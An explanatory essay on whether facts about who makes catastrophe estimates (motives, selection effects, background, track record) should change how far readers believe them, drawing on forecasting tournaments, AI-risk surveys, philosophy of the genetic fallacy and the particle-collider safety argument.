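# Whether facts about who makes a catastrophe estimate should change how far we believe it

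## The estimates, the people who make them, and the dispute

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that a hazard such as nuclear war, an engineered disease, an asteroid or artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone or permanently wreck civilisation within a given period. Few people publish such estimates. Most of these estimators chose the subject, and many have a career, a reputation or a company that depends on the answer. Readers disagree about whether these facts should change how far they believe an estimate. Some say they should not, because where a claim comes from does not settle whether it is true, and arguing as if it did is the genetic fallacy. Others say the reliability of a source is evidence like any other, especially when a number rests on judgment that nobody else can check.

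### How far the estimates differ

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in the relevant hazards and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over horizons of up to about two years. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Participants explained their reasoning to one another and could earn money by persuading the other side. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left neither group materially closer to the other, although both had access to the same arguments. Some participants later recalled hasty notes and slow replies, so the discussion was probably less thorough than its length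 suggests.

The gaps between estimates can be much wider for single hazards. The philosopher Toby Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), and readers of the tournament's results soon compared the two.

| Hazard | Superforecasters' median, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe within about a century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
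| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |

Ord counts permanent collapse that leaves survivors as well as extinction, which explains some of the difference, but probably not a factor of 300. He and the superforecasters also rank the hazards differently. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to end humanity, while Ord thought the pathogen was thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

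Even among people who work in the field, estimates of the risk from AI span nearly the whole probability scale. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates, including those of the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%). In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged over ten orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

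Estimates differ partly because the questions differ. In May and June 2026, forecasters considered a disaster short of extinction, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of this by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who agree about the danger may therefore still differ fivefold because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Wording can matter far more. titotal recounts that a sample of American college graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 when researchers asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed respondents the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for a chance of "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15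 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Nobody has shown that specialists are as easily swayed, and an employee of the institute thought they were probably less so, since most had settled views beforehand.

### Why the past does not decide

Humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody could have recorded it if it had, so optimists and pessimists alike have no past cases to base their estimates on. Our long survival is some evidence that the risk from hazards that have stayed constant through history is low, but it is almost no evidence about the risk from new weapons and machines.

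One remedy is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. Titotal tries this with terrorism, where the data are unusually good. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and the death tolls follow a power law, meaning that attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold rise in deaths. Titotal extends the curve to the whole human race and gets a probability of extinction by terrorist attack of about 3 in a billion over the next fifty years, but advises readers not to take that number very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extension needs another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would reduce the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, and the slope varied a good deal within the fifty years of data.

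Asteroids are a better case because astronomers can estimate how often large ones strike. But the risk to humanity also depends on whether people could deflect one, and astronomers have no comparable record of attempts. AI is a worse case because there are too few deaths from it to establish a trend, and those few would involve present systems, while the estimates concern future ones.

Waiting to see what happens does not help much either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether survival to 2100 would show who was right, the specialists with their 3% estimate for extinction through AI or the superforecasters with their 0.4%. The specialists gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so someone who began undecided between them would end up favouring the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. Survival would count heavily against a 99% estimate of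 extinction, but only in 2100, long after anyone needed to act on the estimate.

The remaining estimates are judgment-based, meaning that their size depends on weighings the estimator cannot fully set out for others to check. This is why people are interested in who makes them.

### The challenge

In an early internet forum exchange about an organisation that warned of danger from AI, one commenter argued that organisations devoted to preventing doom are very bad places to look for its actual probability. He reasoned that such organisations form when people perceive a risk, and that the people most likely to found them are those with the highest estimates. Once an organisation exists, he said, it tries to grow, and since donors give in proportion to the danger they perceive, it has reason to promote a high number. He accepted that such groups might do good and might even turn out to be right.

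The chain contains two mechanisms that need separate treatment, funding and selection. Funding works through incentives and suggests that somebody shades the truth. Selection can skew what the public hears without any dishonesty, because if many people make honest but imperfect guesses, and only those who guess highest go on to found institutes and write reports, the public will hear mostly high guesses. One critic in the exchange readily conceded the selection effect and agreed that readers should consult other sources. Another attacked the incentive story, pointing out that the organisation raised very little money and that most people found its message ridiculous, which makes it an unlikely scheme to profit from fear.

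*Forecasting thread existential risk* (2020), a discussion in which users of the forum LessWrong posted their own probabilities, contains a more careful account of selection. It comes from Michael Aird, who had collected the published figures in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) under the name MichaelA. He thought that the wish to please an audience could push numbers up or down, depending on the audience, but that the stronger bias probably lay in who makes estimates at all. People who think the risk is small seldom produce a number. They also spend little time studying the risk, so few would listen if they did. A reader who listens only to people who have studied the subject is therefore selecting partly for higher estimates. Aird compared this to his own silence on tax policy, which he had never shown he could reason well about because he believed other things mattered more.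 He would go on listening to the specialists and saw no need for a massive correction, but he expected their figures to be higher than those of equally able and informed people who had not been selected for their concern about the risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. It reports a poll of people who came to Harvard in March 2026 to hear a talk about a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median answer was already about 50%, against 5% among the AI researchers. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the Harvard question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and more than two years of technical progress separated the surveys. Professional surveys also have self-selection. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of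 about 20,000 researchers invited to take the AI survey, declined because he thought its questions presupposed an existential threat (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

### Two answers

The first answer is that facts about the people who make an estimate, such as their salaries, friendships and temperament, have no bearing on whether it is true. An astronomer's need for a grant does not affect an asteroid's course. On this view, a reader who wants to know about a hazard should look at the arguments for it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, comments on both the people and the hazard. He finds it paradoxical that the heads of leading AI companies signed a public warning of extinction, and describes AI's promoters as using the prospect "as a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with". But most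 of the essay argues that present systems improve themselves only in limited ways and toward objectives that people supply, and that nothing yet shows a self-sustaining growth of general intelligence. That argument would be just as strong or weak if every remark about the promoters were unfair.

The second answer is that facts about an estimator's reliability are relevant, even if it is impolite to mention them, because readers usually cannot reconstruct the estimate themselves. The arguments may show that a danger exists without showing why its probability should be 10% rather than 1%. For the number itself, readers have to rely on the estimator's judgment, and how much they should trust that judgment depends on how often it is right.

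The two answers are compatible, since the first concerns whether a claim is true and the second concerns how much weight a report deserves. The dispute is over how much of a given estimate is argument and how much is report, and people sometimes misjudge this about their own estimates. One participant in the 2020 thread put the chance that advanced AI turns out badly at about 50%, citing the range of opinion among well-informed people. Aird asked whether he was adopting other people's beliefs. The participant agreed that he was, but added that those people made reasonable arguments, which was "kind of like believing it because of the arguments instead of the people". Aird replied that those people's views averaged closer to 30%.

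### The terms, with a witness as the example

Suppose a witness reports that the car that fled an accident was blue. One car in five in the town is blue, so before hearing her a juror gives that colour a probability of 20%. This is the juror's prior, the probability held without the report. The witness calls 90% of blue cars blue, but she also calls 30% of other cars blue. The likelihood ratio of her report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so the juror's probability rises to about 43%. Deference is moving toward the witness's view because she holds it. If she states how confident she is in her reports, her calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often she is right.

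Now the juror learns that the street lamps at that corner make every car look blue. The witness would have given the same report whatever the car's colour, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the juror goes back to 20%. The lamps undercut her report, which means they remove the support it gave without supporting the opposite conclusion. A camera recording of a red car would rebut the report by giving evidence that it is false. The argument about the lamps is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief lacks support because the process behind it does not track the truth. A juror who concluded from the lamps that the car was *not* blue would be committing the genetic fallacy. Similarly, a reader who rejects a 50% estimate of catastrophe as worthless returns to the probability he would have held without it, which need not be near zero.

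Learning that the witness had not slept for two nights would give the juror higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence. It concerns her, not the car. Such facts can also become irrelevant. Once the juror has watched a clear recording, the witness's eyesight and sleep no longer change the probability, because the recording screens them off.

### Motive, background and past performance

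A motive is something the estimator stands to gain or lose by reporting a particular number. People usually suspect money, but titotal mentions a subtler motive, which is that people who work on AI safety may prefer to believe they are saving humanity rather than fixing software. Motives can also lower an estimate. Aird noted that people close to universities or government may report lower figures to avoid sounding crazy, and Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers may underrate the dangers of a field they chose as a career. A motive gives someone a reason to report a certain number whether or not it is right, but it doesn't show that they acted on that reason.

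Background covers training, community, and how someone came to the subject and to the number, so it includes selection effects. In the 2022 tournament about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. It would be rash to infer the experts' estimates from that fact, because their median for nuclear extinction, 0.55%, was more than five times the figure given by Ord, a prominent member of the movement. Background also affects whether agreement counts as evidence. Titotal imagines a respected thinker who suggests 5% for some new hazard, after which others choose figures near 5% out of respect, and the cluster looks like a consensus. Something similar may have happened with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. When Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 of them, the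 middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments.

Past performance, meaning how an estimator's earlier predictions turned out, comes closest to measuring how far to believe a new estimate, but there is little of it for catastrophe estimates. The superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has yet shown that their skill extends to forecasts as far out as 2100. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, so scoring the short-range forecasts may do little to separate them from the sceptics.

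A reader who has an estimate and some facts of these kinds about who made it has several questions to answer. Their order matters because the answer to an early question can make later ones unnecessary.

1. What exactly does the estimate cover: which event, over what period, and on what assumptions?
2. Is the fact about the estimator supposed to show that the claim is false, or only that the estimator's word is worth less?
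3. How much of the support can the reader check directly, and how much rests on the estimator's judgment?
4. Do people of whom this fact is true do better or worse on questions of this kind?
5. Given the fact, how much more probable was such an estimate if the danger is great than if it is small, and what probability does that leave?
6. Does the same doubt apply to the reader's own view, and would the reader have raised it against a low estimate?

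## What the charge of genetic fallacy rules out and what it allows

Suppose the director of an institute that studies pandemics puts the chance of an engineered disease killing everyone this century at 10%. The institute lives on donations, and frightened donors give more. A reader who learns this could draw any of three conclusions:

- She gains from alarm, so the risk is low.
- She gains from alarm, so her saying so is weaker evidence.
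- She gains from alarm, so her argument is unsound.

The charge of genetic fallacy may be correct for one of these inferences and wrong for another, because one is about a disease, one is about a report and one is about an argument. It therefore helps readers to start by writing out which inference they are drawing.

### Testing the three inferences

Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, examines an argument with the same form as the inference to a low risk. A man called Andy claims that someone is closely monitoring everything he does. A critic replies that Andy has paranoid schizophrenia and that the belief is a symptom of it, so the claim is false. According to Ward, the reply fails as a deductive argument because its premises don't guarantee its conclusion. People worried about Andy's welfare might be watching him without the critic's knowledge. The reply usually fails as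 an inductive argument too, because the premises don't make the conclusion probable. If the people who care about Andy know of his illness, they are more likely to keep an eye on him, so his illness may even make his claim more probable.

The director's case is similar. Fear brings in donations whether or not the disease is likely. But real hazards also create jobs for people who study them, so we should expect some people to have a financial stake in real dangers as well as imaginary ones. A country with active volcanoes, for example, probably employs more volcanologists than one without.

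The reader could make the inference valid by adding a premise, such as that the risk is low whenever people gain from alarm, but that premise is plainly false. Ward finds the same problem with a premise that would make the argument of Andy's critic valid. A weaker premise, that the risk is *usually* low when people gain from alarm, might be true, but to support it the reader would need evidence about how often hazards turn out to be serious.

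Inferring that an argument is unsound from the motives of the person who makes it fails for a simpler reason. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and motives affect neither. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose an election. It would be a mistake to conclude that her position is wrong, or that it must be right if it had cost her campaign donations. Similarly, a researcher who gives up a good salary to warn the public may deserve admiration, but her sacrifice doesn't make her argument any sounder.

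The inference to weaker evidence does not commit the genetic fallacy, because its conclusion is about the report's value as evidence. If a low figure would cost the director donations, she may be fairly likely to say 10% even when the danger is slight, and then her saying it is weaker evidence that the danger is great. This inference needs no premise about the disease, but it does require some reason to think that people in her position respond to such incentives, and it leaves open how much weaker the evidence becomes.

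### Where the charge came from

According to Klement, the term "genetic fallacy" probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. It originally referred to the mistake of confusing a scientific theory's logical structure with its history. He cites *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934), a textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, as an example of this use.

The charge of genetic fallacy is usually justified by a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, meaning how a scientist actually came upon an idea, and the context of justification, meaning how the facts support it. He left discovery to psychologists, sociologists and historians. Ward cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that this mattered at the time because, if who proposes a hypothesis has no bearing on its scientific validity, science cannot be divided into "Jewish"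 and "Aryan".

Sigmund Freud, by contrast, had traced the belief that good is rewarded and evil punished after death to the helplessness of childhood, and concluded that people were not justified in holding it. Even if he was right about the psychology, his conclusion follows only if believers have no other grounds for the belief, and it would not show that the belief is false.

Philosophers have never agreed on one definition of the genetic fallacy. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, lists several, including judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it, and confusing a thing's historical origin with its logical nature. Klement points out that one textbook defines the fallacy as trying to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, but explains the error by saying that origins are irrelevant. If so, praising a source to support a conclusion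 would be just as fallacious. A defender of the director who dismisses all talk of her funding because origins are irrelevant cannot then appeal to her professorship.

### When origins are evidence

Klement describes several cases in which the origin of a belief bears on its truth. If someone believes the cat is on the mat because she saw it there from a few feet away in good light, her belief is probably true, since beliefs formed this way nearly always are. He thinks arguments from origins succeed more often when they support a belief than when they attack it, because many ways of forming beliefs are reliable, but few lead people to falsehoods more often than to truths.

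We usually have to infer how a belief arose. Klement gives the example of being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be held in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He knows that he doesn't form such beliefs by guessing, so the best explanation of his belief is that he picked it up from a newspaper or some other reliable source, and from this he infers that it is probably true.

People often reason this way about catastrophe. The heads of leading AI companies signed a warning of extinction, which seems a strange way to promote a product. Someone might conclude that the danger is real because the best explanation for the warning is that they have seen something frightening. Someone might also think so many specialists would not be worried unless there was something to worry about.

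A critic can answer such an argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. Executives may be warning of danger to advertise the power of their products, or the people who become specialists may mainly be those who were already worried. Klement argues that this reply is legitimate, though it looks like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the argument under attack was itself about where the belief came from. If the critic's explanation is better, that argument is unsound, but this does not show that the danger is small or that other arguments for it fail.

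The rival explanation has to be better, not just available. Klement notes that new facts can overturn an inference to the best explanation. If a man in a business suit walks into a convenience store, he is probably going to buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. Facts about an estimator work the same way. Funding might seem a good explanation of the director's 10% estimate until the reader learns that she published the same figure years before she had any donors.

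Sometimes the evidence for a belief becomes so strong that the belief's origin no longer matters. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in his essay *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) that chemists now have enough experimental evidence for the ring that it wouldn't matter if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. On his account, people commit the fallacy when they present a fact about a claim's origin as if it settled the question, even though the claim has other support.

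Yudkowsky contrasts this with Deep Blue, a chess computer. We can't check all the positions it searches, so we base our trust in its moves on what we know about how its program works. He thinks that when clear-cut evidence is missing, people should pay attention to sources and distrust those with untrustworthy motives "if they cannot present arguments independent of their own authority". Part of the director's case can be checked, because biologists can produce evidence that dangerous pathogens exist, whoever first raised the alarm. But her figure of 10% may rest largely on judgment that a reader can only take on trust.

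Yudkowsky also says that technical arguments take priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them. A commenter on the essay thought this gave too little weight to motives. He imagined scientists at a drug company who know that one side effect could ruin their product. They work hard and honestly to show that the drug doesn't cause it, and so spend little time looking for others. He was right that a motive can affect which questions people investigate. A reader who has verified every statement in the director's report may still be relying on her to have mentioned the evidence on the other side. But the commenter went too far in concluding that readers should heavily discount any argument from people who stand to make money by it, however good the evidence, because the finding about the one side effect may be sound.

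### "You just believe that because"

The same issue comes up when people say "you just believe that because your salary depends on it". *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with an example in which White believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps explain his belief and is also a good reason for it. So pointing to a cause of someone's belief is a criticism only if that cause gives no support to the belief.

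Critics sometimes add, "you would have believed it anyway". Perhaps the director would be just as alarmed if engineered diseases were not very dangerous, but that does not by itself show that the alarm is unreasonable. If I posted a letter last week, I probably believe that it has arrived, and I would believe the same if it had gone astray. My belief is still reasonable because nearly all letters arrive. A father whose loyalty would make him believe in his daughter's innocence whatever she had done can also have proof of it, such as a recording that clears her.

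In both cases the belief has good support, even though the person would have held it anyway. But the objection does show that other people learn little from the fact that the person holds it. A neighbour who hears the father insist that his daughter is innocent should ask to see the recording. Likewise, if the director would have been alarmed in any case, the reader learns very little from her alarm, but her evidence might still be excellent.

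A different worry is that someone would have believed something else if their life had gone differently. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by virtue of meaning and statements that are true because of how the world is, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

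Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, thought Cohen had nothing to worry about. If Cohen's reasons are good, he can count himself lucky to have gone to a university where he learned them. Vavova objects that this view would allow people to ignore even very strong higher-order evidence. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you ought to doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about which city is the capital.

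Another response is that reasonable people can sometimes draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so the views held at Oxford and Harvard might both have been reasonable. The same could be true of the specialists and superforecasters who still disagreed after four months of discussion. Vavova replies that this helps only if each person has followed their own standards. Someone who values consistency may still form inconsistent beliefs through bias or wishful thinking, and an irrelevant influence they learn about can be a sign that this has happened.

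White thinks worries like Cohen's get whatever force they have from other sources, such as disagreement. In his view, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people at Harvard considered the arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. White also considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. He agrees that Cohen should still worry, but thinks this is because capable people trained at Harvard would disagree with him. Just imagining someone who disagrees would not be enough, since one can do that for any belief.

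Vavova answers that influence can be a problem even when everyone agrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population into the same belief, nobody would dissent, but the belief would still be suspect. She thinks disagreement and irrelevant influence are both evidence that someone has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, if every estimator in a field depended on the same donors, their agreement would not remove a doubt about the donors' influence.

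But almost every belief has been shaped by some irrelevant influence, so Vavova needs a way to tell which influences matter. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you. Afterwards, the experimenters tell you that the video contained hidden images for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw these images found the data compelling. They won't say which group you were in. You should now be less confident. You can't restore your confidence by reasoning that pets do help, that you believe they help, and that you must therefore have been in the group that saw no images. The experimenters might also have seen hidden images at some point, but they have no particular reason to think so, whereas there is a 50% chance that you saw them.

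Vavova concludes from this that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. She calls this the Good Independent Reason Principle. A reason is independent if it does not depend on the belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

A stronger principle would require people to revise their beliefs unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. White objects that such demands lead to a very general scepticism, because nobody can set aside everything they believe and then prove that they are reliable. Vavova agrees that this principle is too demanding, and her own applies only when there is positive evidence of error.

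Vavova wrote the principle for people examining their own beliefs, but it also applies to a reader examining someone else's estimate. Anyone might be biased, so the mere possibility that the director is biased should not change how far the reader believes her. The reader needs a reason to think bias is likely in her case, and that reason must not come from the disputed conclusion. A sceptic who says she must be biased, because no unbiased person would say 10%, is using his own low estimate to discredit hers. The director would make the same mistake if she replied that her funding can't have misled her because the risk is 10%.

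The comparison with other people matters too. Vavova imagines that Harvard's leading philosopher was extremely charismatic and Oxford's was a bore. Cohen would then have some reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to copy their teachers uncritically, and he might not need to revise his belief at all. She offers no general formula for how much to revise, since that depends on how likely the influence is and how badly it distorts judgment. A fact may also be worrying, but not enough to justify giving up a belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they can still give someone a reason to do something about the belief.

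### Why discounting ends at the prior

A successful challenge to an estimator works like the street lamps in the witness example. It undercuts the estimate, and the reader goes back to his prior, not to zero. To see why a motive such as the director's does no more than that, suppose for simplicity that the danger is either great or small. The likelihood ratio of her report is then

P(she reports 10% | the danger is great) / P(she reports 10% | the danger is small).

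If the director gains from alarm, she becomes more likely to report 10% even when the danger is small. That raises the bottom number and brings the ratio closer to 1, where her report makes no difference. For the ratio to fall below 1, she would have to be *more* likely to report 10% when the danger is small than when it is great, and wanting donations gives her no reason to do that. Her motive therefore weakens her report as evidence of great danger, but doesn't turn it into evidence that the danger is small.

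A worthless estimate should leave a reader's probability where it was, rather than move it to 50% as if the estimate were a coin toss. Klement gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. He says that it is right half the time, so getting a belief from one is no evidence that the belief is false. "Half the time" is an average over many questions, and does not make the probability 50% on any particular one. If a reader thought there was a 1% chance that an engineered disease would kill everyone, and the eight-ball answered "yes", he should still think the chance is 1%.

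Discounting an alarming estimate can make a reader more worried. Suppose he started at 20%, read the director's estimate of 10%, and came down to 15% out of respect for her expertise. If he then decides her judgment is worthless, he should go back up to 20%. But he should keep anything he learned from her that he has checked. If she pointed him to a laboratory accident that he has since confirmed from official records, his probability without her estimate should still take that accident into account.

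Yudkowsky warns that people tend to find support everywhere for an idea they have accepted, so they may keep believing it after they stop trusting its source. He advises them to reconsider everything they got from that source, and to be very suspicious if all of it still seems right. But he says they are not entitled to reject the source's conclusions outright. Queloz attributes a similarly modest view to Ward, that arguments from origins are useful for calling a justification into question without conclusively undermining it.

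The exception is a source that errs systematically in one direction. Klement calls a way of forming beliefs "anti-reliable" if it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement's example is teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. If the parents are usually right, such a teenager's belief in a claim is evidence against that claim.

A reader can treat an alarm as evidence of safety only if they know that the alarm is more common when the danger is small. A long record of false alarms is not enough to establish this. Suppose someone announces every January the exact day on which the world will end that year. His predictions always fail because the world was always very unlikely to end on any given day, and his choosing 14 May does not make that day any safer.

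A more realistic exception is an estimator whose figures are consistently too high. Suppose the director's many forecasts about smaller outbreaks had usually been about three times too high. If the same error carried over to extinction, the reader could correct her 10% to roughly 3% instead of ignoring it. The corrected estimate would still be evidence, and it could lower the estimate of a reader who started at 5%. But the reader would need to know the direction and approximate size of the error. As Vavova points out, people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them. A financial motive may suggest the direction, but a reader would need a record of forecasts and outcomes to estimate the size.

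## Separating the argument that can be checked from the judgment that must be trusted

The report behind the pandemic director's 10% estimate may contain experiments and accident records that others can check, but she alone decided how to weigh them to reach that figure. Her donors and past forecasts should affect how far we trust her judgment a good deal, but they have very little bearing on whether the experiments are right. The reader therefore needs to know how much of the 10% comes from the evidence and how much from her judgment.

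### When the argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky explains the principle in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with the example of a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. A sensible listener will believe the geologist much more readily. But if both then present full technical cases, with references, and the cases are equally good, the geologist has little or no advantage with a listener who can follow them. Knowing someone's credentials doesn't make the quality of their argument irrelevant in the same way. If someone gives a poor argument and says it is the best available, it hardly matters whether he is a physicist or a clown.

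This follows from how experts come to believe things. If a claim is true, there will usually be evidence for it, and experts who see the evidence will tend to accept the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that evidence exists, but someone who has already examined that evidence doesn't need the sign. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument).

Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a pavement that a sprinkler makes slippery. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

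The equation holds only if the reader can judge the whole argument. Mathematics comes closest to meeting this condition. Yudkowsky says he found a minor error in a book by E. T. Jaynes, a much more experienced authority on probability, and algebra was enough to settle who was right. But a reader who can't follow a technical argument has to go by who is making it, and people often overestimate how much they have understood. Even a competent reader may meet a step that only someone with thirty years' practice can assess.

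Arguments are also often incomplete, so facts about the author can still matter even after the reader has checked everything in the report. The director may have seen confidential accident reports that she can't publish, and then her belief is evidence of something her argument leaves out. Or she may have settled on 10% years ago and looked up the evidence afterwards. An experienced author is also more likely to know of any evidence on the other side.

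Another problem is that people sometimes look for arguments on only one side. In another essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the markings on the boxes and then writes down the probability that the diamond is in box B, so different markings would have led her to a different number. A hired arguer writes down the box of whichever owner pays him more, then looks for markings to support that choice, so his conclusion is evidence only of who paid him. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the pseudonymous blogger dkl9 (2023) replies that it is hard to argue convincingly for many false claims, so a convincing case still counts for something. How much it counts depends on how easily a clever person could have made an equally good case for the other box. A vivid story about the end of the world is much easier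 to produce than an experiment that other laboratories can repeat.

Selection can mislead readers even if nobody is paid and every statement is true. The LessWrong forum's page on *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Zack M. Davis, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), pictures reality as a three-sided die with one blue, one green and one grey face, where blue stands for a fact that suits one political party. If that party watches thirty rolls and publishes only the blue ones, its readers will see about ten blue results and may conclude that the die nearly always lands on blue. But a reader who knows there were thirty rolls will realise that a fair die would be expected to give ten blues.

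Someone who spends a career looking for ways a disease could kill everyone may find many sound arguments that it could. A reader who checks them all still won't know how many sound arguments there are that some people would survive. The arguments still deserve attention, but the reader also has reason to look for the best case made by people who searched for reasons some would survive.

### The safety of particle colliders

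Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, some people feared it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety argument, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) summarises in three parts.

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
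- If black holes didn't evaporate, cosmic rays would already have made them here, since cosmic rays hit the Earth with enormous energy. These black holes would be moving fast, and could have passed harmlessly through the planet only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate would be unable to do that either.
- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

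Each part of Giddings and Mangano's argument covers the possibility that the earlier parts are wrong. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Most people can follow the outline of the argument, but very few can check the calculations.

Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation like this gives the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The reader wants the probability of disaster, and the argument might be wrong. If X is the disaster and A is the argument's being sound, then

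P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument puts the probability of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from a possible mistake, and the total is about a hundred times the argument's estimate. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both unknowns in their example, which gives a total of just over 1 in a million.

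Even a much lower estimate from the physicists would hardly help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Using 10<sup>-40</sup> in the formula instead of 1 in a billion would lower the total by only about 1%.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An important safety argument for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had about thirty steps. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The safety case did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's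 survival as evidence that natural collisions are safe, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the error.

However, their correction gave a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit of 2 in a billion. The safety argument was flawed, but the machine was probably no more dangerous than people had thought. This is only one case, and the correction relies on assumptions of its own, but it suggests that P(X | not A) can be very small. The formula doesn't supply this probability, so the reader has to judge it, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the flaw term in the example would fall to 1 in a billion, no larger than the risk the argument itself gives.

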